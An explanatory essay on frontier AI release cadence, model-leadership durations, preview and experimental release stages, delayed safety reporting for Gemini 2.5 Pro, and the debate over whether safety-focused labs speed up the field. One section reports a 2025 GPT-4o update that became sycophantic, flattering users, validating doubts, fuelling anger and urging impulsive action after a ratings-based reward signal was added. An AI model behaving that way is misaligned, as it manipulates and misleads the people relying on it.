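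One release every 18 days from two labs averages one every 36 days from each, close to Segreto's figures for the same companies. The 2023 figure is less reliable because it is based on so few models. One model every 73 days is only five in a year, which would fit GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the first three versions of Claude. Counting a sixth would have changed the figure to 61 days.

A survey by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei suggests that the acceleration goes beyond these two labs. Nikkei measured how often five American and four Chinese companies each updated their high-performance models, and found an average interval of 44 days since April 2026, a third of the earlier figure. 新浪网's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026) relayed the result. Nikkei averaged the companies' own cycles instead of pooling their releases, so new labs could not have shortened the interval just by adding more releases. They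 could still have lowered the average by updating their models more often than the older companies did.

### What different counts leave out

The largest published count lists 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, so the average interval fell from 17.4 days to 6.6 and then 4.3. It comes from the *Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker*, Mehmet Baykar's list of public language models from ten major labs. The tracker leaves out image and audio models, research checkpoints and fine-tuned variants, but otherwise counts releases generously. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, made the numbers better known and includes a warning about possible extraction errors.

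| Count | Labs | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animation on X | OpenAI and Anthropic | 73 days | – | – | 18 days (to September) |
| Segreto | Seven | 38 days | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days (to July) |
| Baykar, via Keenable | Ten | 17.4 days | 6.6 days | 4.3 days | 3.9 days (to July) |

Baykar's and Segreto's lists show different trends for 2026. Baykar's has 55 releases in the first seven months, or about 94 a year, only 12% more than in 2025. Segreto found almost as many flagships in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. This may be because labs were already releasing many smaller models in 2025 and have since started updating their flagships more often. The difference could also come from which labs and models each list includes.

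SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) used a much stricter rule, counting only flagship models and major version changes since the start of 2023. It was a response to Ethan Mollick, a business professor, who had said on 19 June that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing products faster while other labs were not. He theorized that even a weak form of AI self-improvement would produce this pattern. The totals were 13 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, 8 for Google, 7 for Meta and 5 for DeepSeek. Over the latest four quarters, Anthropic had made six releases, OpenAI five and Meta none. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rates had at least doubled since the start of 2023. DeepSeek's rate was steady, and Google's was roughly steady until a burst in the second quarter of 2026.

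The plot supports Mollick's description of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is less reliable for the other labs. SwiftAlerts and Segreto wrote that Meta had not released a frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI's data include Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026 and which scored only half a point below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch's index. SwiftAlerts also said it excluded point releases, but it listed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 among the models that counted. With five or six releases per lab in a year, a few decisions about which models to count can determine whether a lab's line bends upward. SwiftAlerts acknowledged that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same curve as self-improvement.

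Counting rules affect the totals even for a single company. Baykar's list has 27 Anthropic releases from 2023 to July 2026, while SwiftAlerts' has 13 up to June 2026. For Google, Baykar's list has 26 and SwiftAlerts' has 8, though Baykar's goes back further.

Much of this gap comes from small updates. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant to make its answers more measured in tone, without giving it a new number. Most counts would miss that update but include GPT-5.1, which had a new number and a slightly lower score than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. *Visual reference for frontier large language models*, a chart on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes new models from updates mainly by how developers "describe and market" them, so a count that uses this rule partly measures the labs' marketing.

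Numbered updates to Google's smaller Flash models have accumulated quickly. By 8 October 2026, Google had replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash with 3.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8. A year earlier, a company might have made changes of this size without announcing a new version, or saved them for the next large release. Segreto pointed out that a lab can switch to smaller, more frequent releases only once. Some of the fall in release intervals therefore comes from a one-time change in habits and will not continue at the same rate.

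Forecasts based on these curves are doubtful. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, reposted the animation with a prediction that new models would arrive daily by early 2027. Segreto instead extended each lab's trend, which gave daily releases from Anthropic around 2031 and from OpenAI around 2033. Google would never reach daily releases on its 2026 trend, because the time between its releases had grown. Segreto was sceptical of these dates too, and rightly, because they extend two or three yearly averages by five years or more.

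The choice of starting point can also make the change look bigger or smaller. Segreto put the wait between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 29 months, but that is the time from OpenAI's offer of GPT-3 to the launch of ChatGPT. The release of GPT-4 came 33 months after that offer.

### How long a model stays the best

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models from different years. By that index, GPT-4 was the best model for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest after GPT-4's were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which credited the analysis to Epoch's Jaeho Lee, noted that GPT-4's long lead also shows how unusual the model was at its release.

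Leads shortened sharply when rivals caught up with GPT-4, but they have shown no clear trend since mid-2025. Based on Epoch's dates and scores, the six leads that began between August 2025 and March 2026 lasted 61, 42, 23, 56, 28 and 49 days. Keenable found a similar pattern using a different ranking of models. The average gap between the last five leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

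Epoch counts a change of leader even when both models come from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini. Globaia, which makes data visualisations, used the same index and found that the record had passed from one lab to another only 12 times since GPT-4.

Some of these changes are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch treats any increase as a new lead and recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's later data put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0, so the change of leader disappeared without a new release. Epoch estimates that several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

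Users' opinions about which model is best may also differ from the index's ranking. Willison wrote that the "best" model changed four times in November 2025, to GPT-5.1, then Gemini 3, then GPT-5.1 Codex Max, then Claude Opus 4.5, which most practitioners thought remained the best for the next couple of months. On Epoch's index, Gemini 3 Pro led from 18 November until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, and Opus 4.5 never led. Willison's readers were mostly interested in programming, which may explain some of the difference.

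The website LMArena ranks models by having people vote between anonymous answers from two of them. Aigazine reported that models that reached first place stayed there for about 35 days on average, and that most fell out of the top five within five months. Votes, practitioners' opinions and benchmarks all suggest that a lead now lasts weeks or a couple of months, though the leading model often differs by measure.

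### How much each release adds

The Decoder observed that the jumps between leading models had become faster but smaller, and Epoch AI's index supports this. On that index, o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1 added another 6 that December. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the record rose by 11.3 points in six steps, or about 1.9 points each.

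The smaller recent gains are consistent with steady progress. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, the model that ends a typical seven-week lead would score 14 × 49/365, or 1.9, points higher than the one it replaces, which is about the size of the recent gains.

Gains within one lab are less even. Opus 4.1 scored 1.2 points higher than Opus 4. The next two versions added 5.3 and 5.9 points, and the two after that only 0.8 and 2.0. The uncertainty range for a typical 2026 model on this index is about ten points wide, so the smaller gains could be noise. The index also doesn't include price. Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than its predecessor, which might matter more to a business than another point or two.

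More frequent releases can make steady progress look faster. Epoch AI warned in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) that "a higher cadence of releases mechanically looks like faster progress". For example, if a lab's internal models improve steadily by 12 points a year and it releases one model a year, its best public model is on average half a year, or 6 points, behind its best internal model. If it releases one a month, the average lag is half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore improves the lab's public models by about 5.5 points on average, even though its research is no faster.

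Epoch dealt with this by drawing a straight line between one record-setting model and the next, so that the score rises gradually instead of in jumps. It also tried three other ways of preparing the data, including one that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its conclusions held in all four versions. Progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it examined: a broad index, a mathematical index and an estimate of how long a task AI can complete. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows each model only five attempts and no outside tools. More frequent releases therefore do not fully explain the apparent acceleration, though they would exaggerate it in an analysis that did not adjust for them.

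Segreto thought the gain per release mattered more than the interval, and preferred to measure it by the length of task a model can complete unaided. Segreto estimated that this length doubles about every seven months. If that rate held constant, a model arriving after 116 days (Anthropic's interval in 2024) could handle tasks about 46% longer than its predecessor. After 29 days, the 2026 interval, the difference would be only 10%, so a user could reasonably skip several such releases.

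### How quickly users switch

Many business customers switch to new models soon after release. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported data from Vercel, which hosts web applications for developers. AI models on its service had a half-life of six weeks, and most AI traffic went to models less than two months old. That half-life is close to the median time a model leads Epoch's index.

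The investor Tunguz (2026) found that 84% of the text processed in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies, went through models that were not state of the art. The six most popular offered about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. This may still be consistent with the evidence above, because customers could be switching quickly between new models that are cheap but not at the frontier. Tunguz counted about 20 releases a month from major labs, far more than the number of new leaders. The two services may also attract different customers.

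Some of the switching is involuntary. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. It scheduled GPT-5.5 for removal from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, on 14 October, less than six months after releasing it. When Google retires a model, it can automatically redirect requests to the replacement, as it did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In traffic data, those customers would appear to have moved to a new model even if they had done nothing.

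Switching to a new model also takes work. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, two months after Opus 5, some existing requests failed because the new model did not accept an old setting for turning off extended reasoning. Anthropic also lowered the default effort level from high to medium, which affected cost and quality, and advised developers to test their settings again. In a demonstration by an Anthropic employee, a customer-service task cost 2.45 cents per ticket on Opus 4.8, 2.02 cents after a direct switch to Opus 5.5, and 1.83 cents with instructions rewritten for the new model.

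## From numbered versions to previews and experimental releases

Software developers can put off switching by asking for a snapshot, a model version with a date in its name that is supposed to stay the same. Snapshots are one of several kinds of release smaller than a numbered generation. A point version such as GPT-5.1 has its own number and usually an announcement. A product such as ChatGPT can change without a new name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after launching it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A lab can also release a model as an "experimental" version or a "preview" before it considers the model finished. Google uses the term "general availability" for the finished stage, when businesses can build products on a stable version.

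Models do not always pass through these stages in order. Google released two experimental models without version numbers, gemini-exp-1114 and gemini-exp-1121, a week apart in November 2024. Gemini 2.0 Pro came out as an experimental model in February 2025, and Google's API changelog lists no finished version. Gemini 3 Pro came out as a preview in November 2025. From January 2026, Google sent developers who asked for "gemini-pro-latest" to that preview, so some of them may have been using an unfinished flagship without choosing to. In March, Google shut the preview down on 11 days' notice and redirected requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also a preview. By contrast, Google released the smaller Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash models straight to general availability between May and September 2026.

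### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from experiment to finished product

Gemini 2.5 Pro went from experimental release through preview to final release in 84 days. It had five names in that time (one experimental, three preview and one final), but they referred to only three different models.

| Date in 2025 | Stage | Who could use it | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | Paying Gemini subscribers; developers in Google AI Studio | None |
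| 29 March | Experimental | All Gemini users, including free ones | None |
| 4 April | First preview (the March model) | Developers, with paid access | First model card on 16 April, longer version on 28 April |
| 6 May | Second preview | Developers | Updated card on 9 May |
| 5 June | Third preview | Developers | – |
| 17 June | General availability | Developers and businesses, as a stable version | Longer report in late June |

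Google presented the experimental model as the best in the world. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google released it first to subscribers and developers, and within days also offered it to organisations that use Workspace, its office software. Free users got it on 29 March, four days after the launch. Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet* quoted Google's explanation on X: "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

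Dated model names did not always refer to a fixed model. When Google released the second preview on 6 May, it automatically redirected requests for the March preview to the new model. The May version was better at writing code, scoring 75.6% on the LiveCodeBench test, up from 70.4%, but it was slightly worse on most of the other benchmarks. Its score on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 86.7% to 83.0%.

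*Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) announced the last step, general availability, with "no changes from the 06-05 preview". With the new label, Google promised customers stability, but the label did not mark a technical difference between an unfinished model and a finished one.

### The dispute over the late model card

By 9 April, Google had still not published a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed to three sets of voluntary promises that this appeared to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models, including its safety tests and limitations. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

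Google answered that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already run safety tests, TIME reported. Doshi said that experimental releases were a limited way to collect feedback and improve a model, and that Google would publish the model card when it launched the production version. That defence would be more reasonable for a small trial than for a model that Google had opened to all Gemini users five days earlier and began charging developers for the next day.

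Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), 22 days after releasing the model. The card compared how often the model and an older Gemini model broke ordinary content rules, but gave no results from tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the card "meager" and suspected that Google either had not finished testing or had decided to withhold results until the model reached all users.

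Google added dangerous-capability results on 28 April, more than a month after the release. In the 9 May version, Google reported that the model had not reached any of its critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. However, the model's ability to help with cyberattacks had set off an early warning.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter released by the campaign group PauseAI. They wrote that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not remove Google's safety obligations. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable,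 and name the outside testers. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the 25 March release.

PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google had broken the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deploying a model, and had explicitly broken another promise to explain how outsiders such as governments took part. The second charge is better supported. A late report does not prove that the testing was late, and Google maintained that it had tested the model before release. But when journalists asked Google in April whether the British or American institutes had received the model, it did not answer.

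OpenAI and xAI also had gaps in their safety reporting. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, 22 days after releasing the tool. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it described as "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. By the time of the lawmakers' letter, xAI had published nothing on the safety of Grok 4, which it had released in July.

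### Previews at OpenAI and selected access at Google

A model released as a preview can still get a safety report on the same day. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, to paying users on 12 September 2024 and published a system card that day. The finished o1 followed on 5 December, 84 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" on 27 February 2025, also with a same-day system card. It went first to subscribers on ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan and to paying developers. OpenAI removed it from its API in July without having released a finished version there.

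By 2026 some labs were opening their strongest models to selected users first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon became generally available. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a listing in the software directory TrustList, Google first gave the model to a group of cybersecurity defenders and planned to add trusted partners gradually, then everyone else "as soon as possible". Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release.

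That took 13 days. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers had to subscribe to a plan that started at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Carbon therefore has two plausible release dates, 15 and 28 days after Argon's.

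### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

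The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI combines several reward signals with different weights. This time it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

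None of OpenAI's checks stopped the launch. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Those given the new version seemed to like it, but this was weak reassurance because people often like flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

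By Sunday something had clearly gone wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal ended about five days after the rollout began.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before wider release. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. It concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

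### The case for small steps

OpenAI has long argued that releasing AI gradually is safer than releasing it in large jumps. In its early 2023 post on AGI, it wrote that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt to it and regulate it while the stakes were still fairly low. After the GPT-4o episode, it again argued, as it had about its API, that real use reveals problems its own testing misses.

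The GPT-4o update supports part of this argument. OpenAI learned about the fault within days and had a recent version to restore. If it had saved a year's changes for one large release, the cause would have been harder to find, and a rollback would have removed many other improvements. A developer can roll back only a model it still hosts, and OpenAI's rollback could not undo any bad advice that people had already acted on.

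But the update also got through partly because OpenAI thought it was small. It wrote that it described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", and this was not one. When a lab divides a large change into many small ones, each may look too minor for a full review, and even a careful reader can lose track of the total change. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a 12.6% improvement in following instructions safely, but the May card reported 4.3% for the same March model because Google had changed its tests in between.

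Frequent releases may also do less to help the public adapt than OpenAI hoped. In November 2026, TMTPost's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, a Chinese article whose title refers to "release inflation", counted four Gemini 4 models in about two months and argued that users were noticing each upgrade less. If people stop paying attention to small upgrades, they could still be surprised by how far the technology has moved.

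Gradual release doesn't require late safety reports, however. OpenAI published system cards for its two previews on the day they came out, and Google tried Carbon on a small group before opening it more widely. A lab can therefore get early feedback without giving everyone an undocumented model, so the argument for gradual release does little to excuse the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### When a safety duty begins

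Under the companies' safety frameworks, when a model must be tested depends mostly on its capability, and labeling it a preview makes little difference. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered every frontier model the company planned to release externally, as well as smaller updates that proved unexpectedly capable. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements from later training had accumulated.

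Google tests its models at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, and does not repeat every test for each release. To make this safe, it sets its early warnings well below the critical levels. Suppose a critical level is 100 points and models gain at most 20 points between rounds of testing. A warning at 80 is then enough, however many releases come in between, because no successor to a model below 80 could reach 100 before the next round. The method fails if capabilities grow faster than expected, so Google also tests after large jumps.

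Google used this system after the cyber warning for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It repeated some of the cybersecurity tests on the May version, which solved 22 of the 48 challenges in the main set, compared with 21 for the March version. For the other categories of severe risk, Google relied on the March results. This approach is sensible if the update is minor.

Google's rule for publishing results was much looser. In April 2025, the company promised one detailed technical report per model family, after general availability. That rule would never have required a report on Gemini 3 Pro, because Google withdrew the model while it was still a preview.

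Calling a model a "preview" or "experimental" matters less under the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business, even if it is free. A free "experimental" model open to the public would normally count. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, too late to cover the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Act exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a trial with a few selected partners could be harder to classify.

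The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act treat a developer's later work on the same large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that releases five point versions from one base model must therefore keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date, but it does not have to redo them from scratch for each version.

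## The view that safety-focused labs set the pace

Some critics blame the acceleration on the labs whose founders set out to make AI safe. They claim that OpenAI started the public race by launching ChatGPT, and that Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, later took the lead and now forces other labs to keep up. These claims concern different companies in different years, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

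### OpenAI and *Decoding Intentions*

The best-known version of the first claim came from Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board. In October 2023 she published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels through CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University where she also worked. The report was mostly about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI.

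Its answer was the costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender pays a price in money, reputation or political support if it goes back on its word. CSET described four kinds:

- tying hands, or making a public commitment, for example to test AI models;
- sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, such as building test facilities;
- installment costs, which the sender pays in the future, such as continuing to let others verify its systems;
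- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but may recover later, such as investing in models that are easier to interpret.

A signal of caution is credible only if it is too expensive for an insincere lab to send. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $10 million to any lab. Outsiders learn little from a safety report that costs $1 million, because an insincere lab would publish one too. They learn more when a lab gives up $50 million in sales, because it would do that only if it valued caution for its own sake.

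One of the report's three case studies compared OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic had given up possible revenue to promote better industry norms. In their view, by waiting until another company released a similar product, Anthropic had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". ConstableJelly (2023), a technology forum commenter who quoted the passage at length, read the system card as the failed signal, but found nothing in the text to suggest that OpenAI should have acted exactly as Anthropic had.

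The word "appeared" makes the report's causal claim tentative. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, was similarly cautious, saying that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". The institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, called the result "toxic competition" and a "race to the bottom". West wanted more attention on AI's present harms than on distant ones, so this criticism of OpenAI also comes from people who do not share Anthropic's worries. The slides and recordings from inside Google are stronger evidence than either publication because they show a rival changing its plans within weeks.

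*Decoding Intentions* supports only the first of the two claims. It criticised OpenAI partly by pointing to a safety-focused lab that had waited.

### Altman's objection

Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner for the report, according to The New York Times. He considered it dangerous to OpenAI, particularly because the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data behind the company's technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the report as academic work on how the public can judge the intentions of AI developers. Altman's quoted objections were about the harm a director's criticism could do, not about whether ChatGPT had set off a race.

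According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said on a podcast that Altman had started lying to other directors to push her off the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relayed a similar account from The New Yorker, whose source said the directors compared notes and found that Altman had misrepresented their views. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but not to being manipulative. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

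Toner denied that the board dismissed Altman to slow OpenAI down, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). She has said the directors acted because they could no longer believe what Altman told them. The dismissal is therefore poor evidence about the pace of releases, although the report that helped cause it was partly about that pace.

On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that the company should soon release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI or someone else did. Altman thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quoted the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

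The email shows that OpenAI's chief executive was already thinking about releases as a way to hold back competitors, but it was not about ChatGPT, so it doesn't explain that launch. ChatGPT's success spurred competitors instead of holding them back, as they hurried to release their own chatbots.

### Anthropic's lead

The second claim depends on Anthropic being a leader, and by 2026 it was a leader in the business market. Axios reported an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, up from 24%, while OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its figures covered only API use, not chatbot subscriptions. Axios credited a new coding product with driving Anthropic's growth.

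Critics found this success hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race". In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, which is consistent with its shorter release intervals. This evidence does not show that other companies sped up because of Anthropic, and Karpf's own explanation was that the development of any new technology "bends toward money".

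The best evidence on that point comes from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He wrote that a leading company can pull its rivals toward safer practice more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He called this a real tension that Anthropic had been trying to manage for six years. An executive has little reason to invent a harm caused by his own success, so the admission deserves some weight. But Amodei does not estimate the size of the effect, and he believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

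### From a new lab to a faster field

The two claims rest on the same chain of reasoning. People who worry about AI start a lab, which adds a competitor. The lab's staff and methods spread to other companies. Its products show that customers will pay, and rivals then raise money to match it. Each step has some documentation but also relies on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise.

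Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they distrusted Altman. In both cases, people who doubted that existing developers would be careful enough created another developer. The view that these labs set the pace assumes that more competitors speed up the whole field, but they could also slow it by spreading scarce researchers and chips across more companies.

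The spread of methods is also easy to document. In 2017 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human preferences, a precursor of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. In January 2020, Kaplan, Amodei and other OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws", which showed that pretraining loss falls predictably as a developer adds parameters, data and computing power. Any company with enough money could then estimate how much a larger training run would reduce the loss. Nobody knows how long others would have taken to find the same result, but Google was probably not many years behind, since it had invented the transformer and had built Meena by then.

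ChatGPT is the strongest evidence that a safety-focused lab's product can show that a market exists. The evidence for Anthropic is less direct. Axios cited data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, showing that about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Many may have added a second supplier instead of switching. If so, Anthropic's products enlarged the market as well as dividing it. Nearly 47% of businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in January 2026, up from less than 7% in 2023, though those businesses tend to adopt technology early.

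Companies raised money to keep up. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic was telling investors it would need a billion dollars over 18 months to build a model ten times more capable than any then available. But investors who backed Anthropic might otherwise have funded a different start-up, perhaps one with less interest in safety. Amazon and Google, two of its largest backers, could have spent more on their own models.

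These assumptions matter because a lab can lead the field without speeding it up. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, an essay sceptical of Anthropic's strategy, raised the possibility that the company's frontier work makes little difference to timing because several other organisations are racing anyway.

On Epoch AI's index, the median record-setting model kept its lead for about seven weeks, which gives a rough idea of a release's direct effect. If a developer had never released one such model, and rivals had kept to their schedules, another public model would have reached a similar level about seven weeks later. Removing a whole company would matter more, especially one that had set several records in a row. Still, if safety-focused labs sped up the field by years, most of that effect must have come from their rivals working harder and spending more.

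Rivals respond to ordinary companies too. Built In attributed OpenAI's December 2025 code red to pressure from Google's Gemini 3, and linked it to the rapid release of GPT-5.2. This is evidence that leaders provoke their competitors, but any leader might do so. Blaming safety-focused labs in particular requires showing that, without their founders' concern about safety, nobody else would have pushed as hard at the same time. That is plausible for OpenAI in 2022, when Google was holding back its own chatbot, but harder to argue for Anthropic in 2026, with OpenAI, Google and several Chinese labs close behind it.

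### Running both races

Anthropic's defenders can accept that leading speeds up the field and still think it worthwhile. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) described the company's approach as a "middle way". Amodei argued that refusing to build AI would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tried to show that a careful company could also succeed commercially, which would give rivals a reason to copy its safety practices. Amodei has also pointed to sacrifices, saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, as reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

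The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December 2026, he wrote that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) so that it could also race to the top. He argued that "this induces others both to race to superintelligence, and to 'the top'". Spreading Anthropic's safety practices to rivals might be worth the extra speed if those practices were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate".

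Mowshowitz attributed the first half of this to Amodei as an admission, but that goes beyond what Amodei wrote. Amodei said that being ahead accelerates the field, and explicitly denied that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In a LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) instead inferred the strategy from Anthropic's behaviour. CA23 thinks the company is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, and would then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 estimates that the lead would be less than a month, leaving very little time for the research that is supposed to justify the race.

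CA23 nevertheless accepts two of the arguments for being near the front: commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and the company has probably improved some of competitors' safety practices.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could have much of this influence from second place. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that is not leading, though not "quite as powerfully". Trying to lead rather than stay a close second therefore makes sense only if the extra influence is worth more than the extra acceleration. Amodei's footnote suggests that the extra influence may be modest. But a close second also puts pressure on the leader, so dropping back one place might not slow the field much either. Nobody has measured how much influence a lab would lose by doing so, or how much the field would slow.

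Amodei could also argue that speed mattered less in the early years. He wrote in September that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. This is a better defence of starting the race early than of making it faster, because the money and rivals that ChatGPT attracted did not disappear after 2023. Suppose models must improve by 100 points between the time they become useful for safety research and the time they become dangerous. If the field improves by 25 points a year, researchers have four years. Starting the race a year earlier moves both dates forward and still leaves four years. But if the race also attracts enough money and competitors to double the rate of progress, researchers have only two.

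### What the view predicts

If safety-focused labs set the pace, their rivals should move faster than planned after one of them launches a new kind of product. Rivals should also put more effort into whatever that lab does best, as they did with chatbots after ChatGPT and might do with coding after Anthropic's success. If computing power and money set the pace instead, progress should continue at about the same rate whichever company leads.

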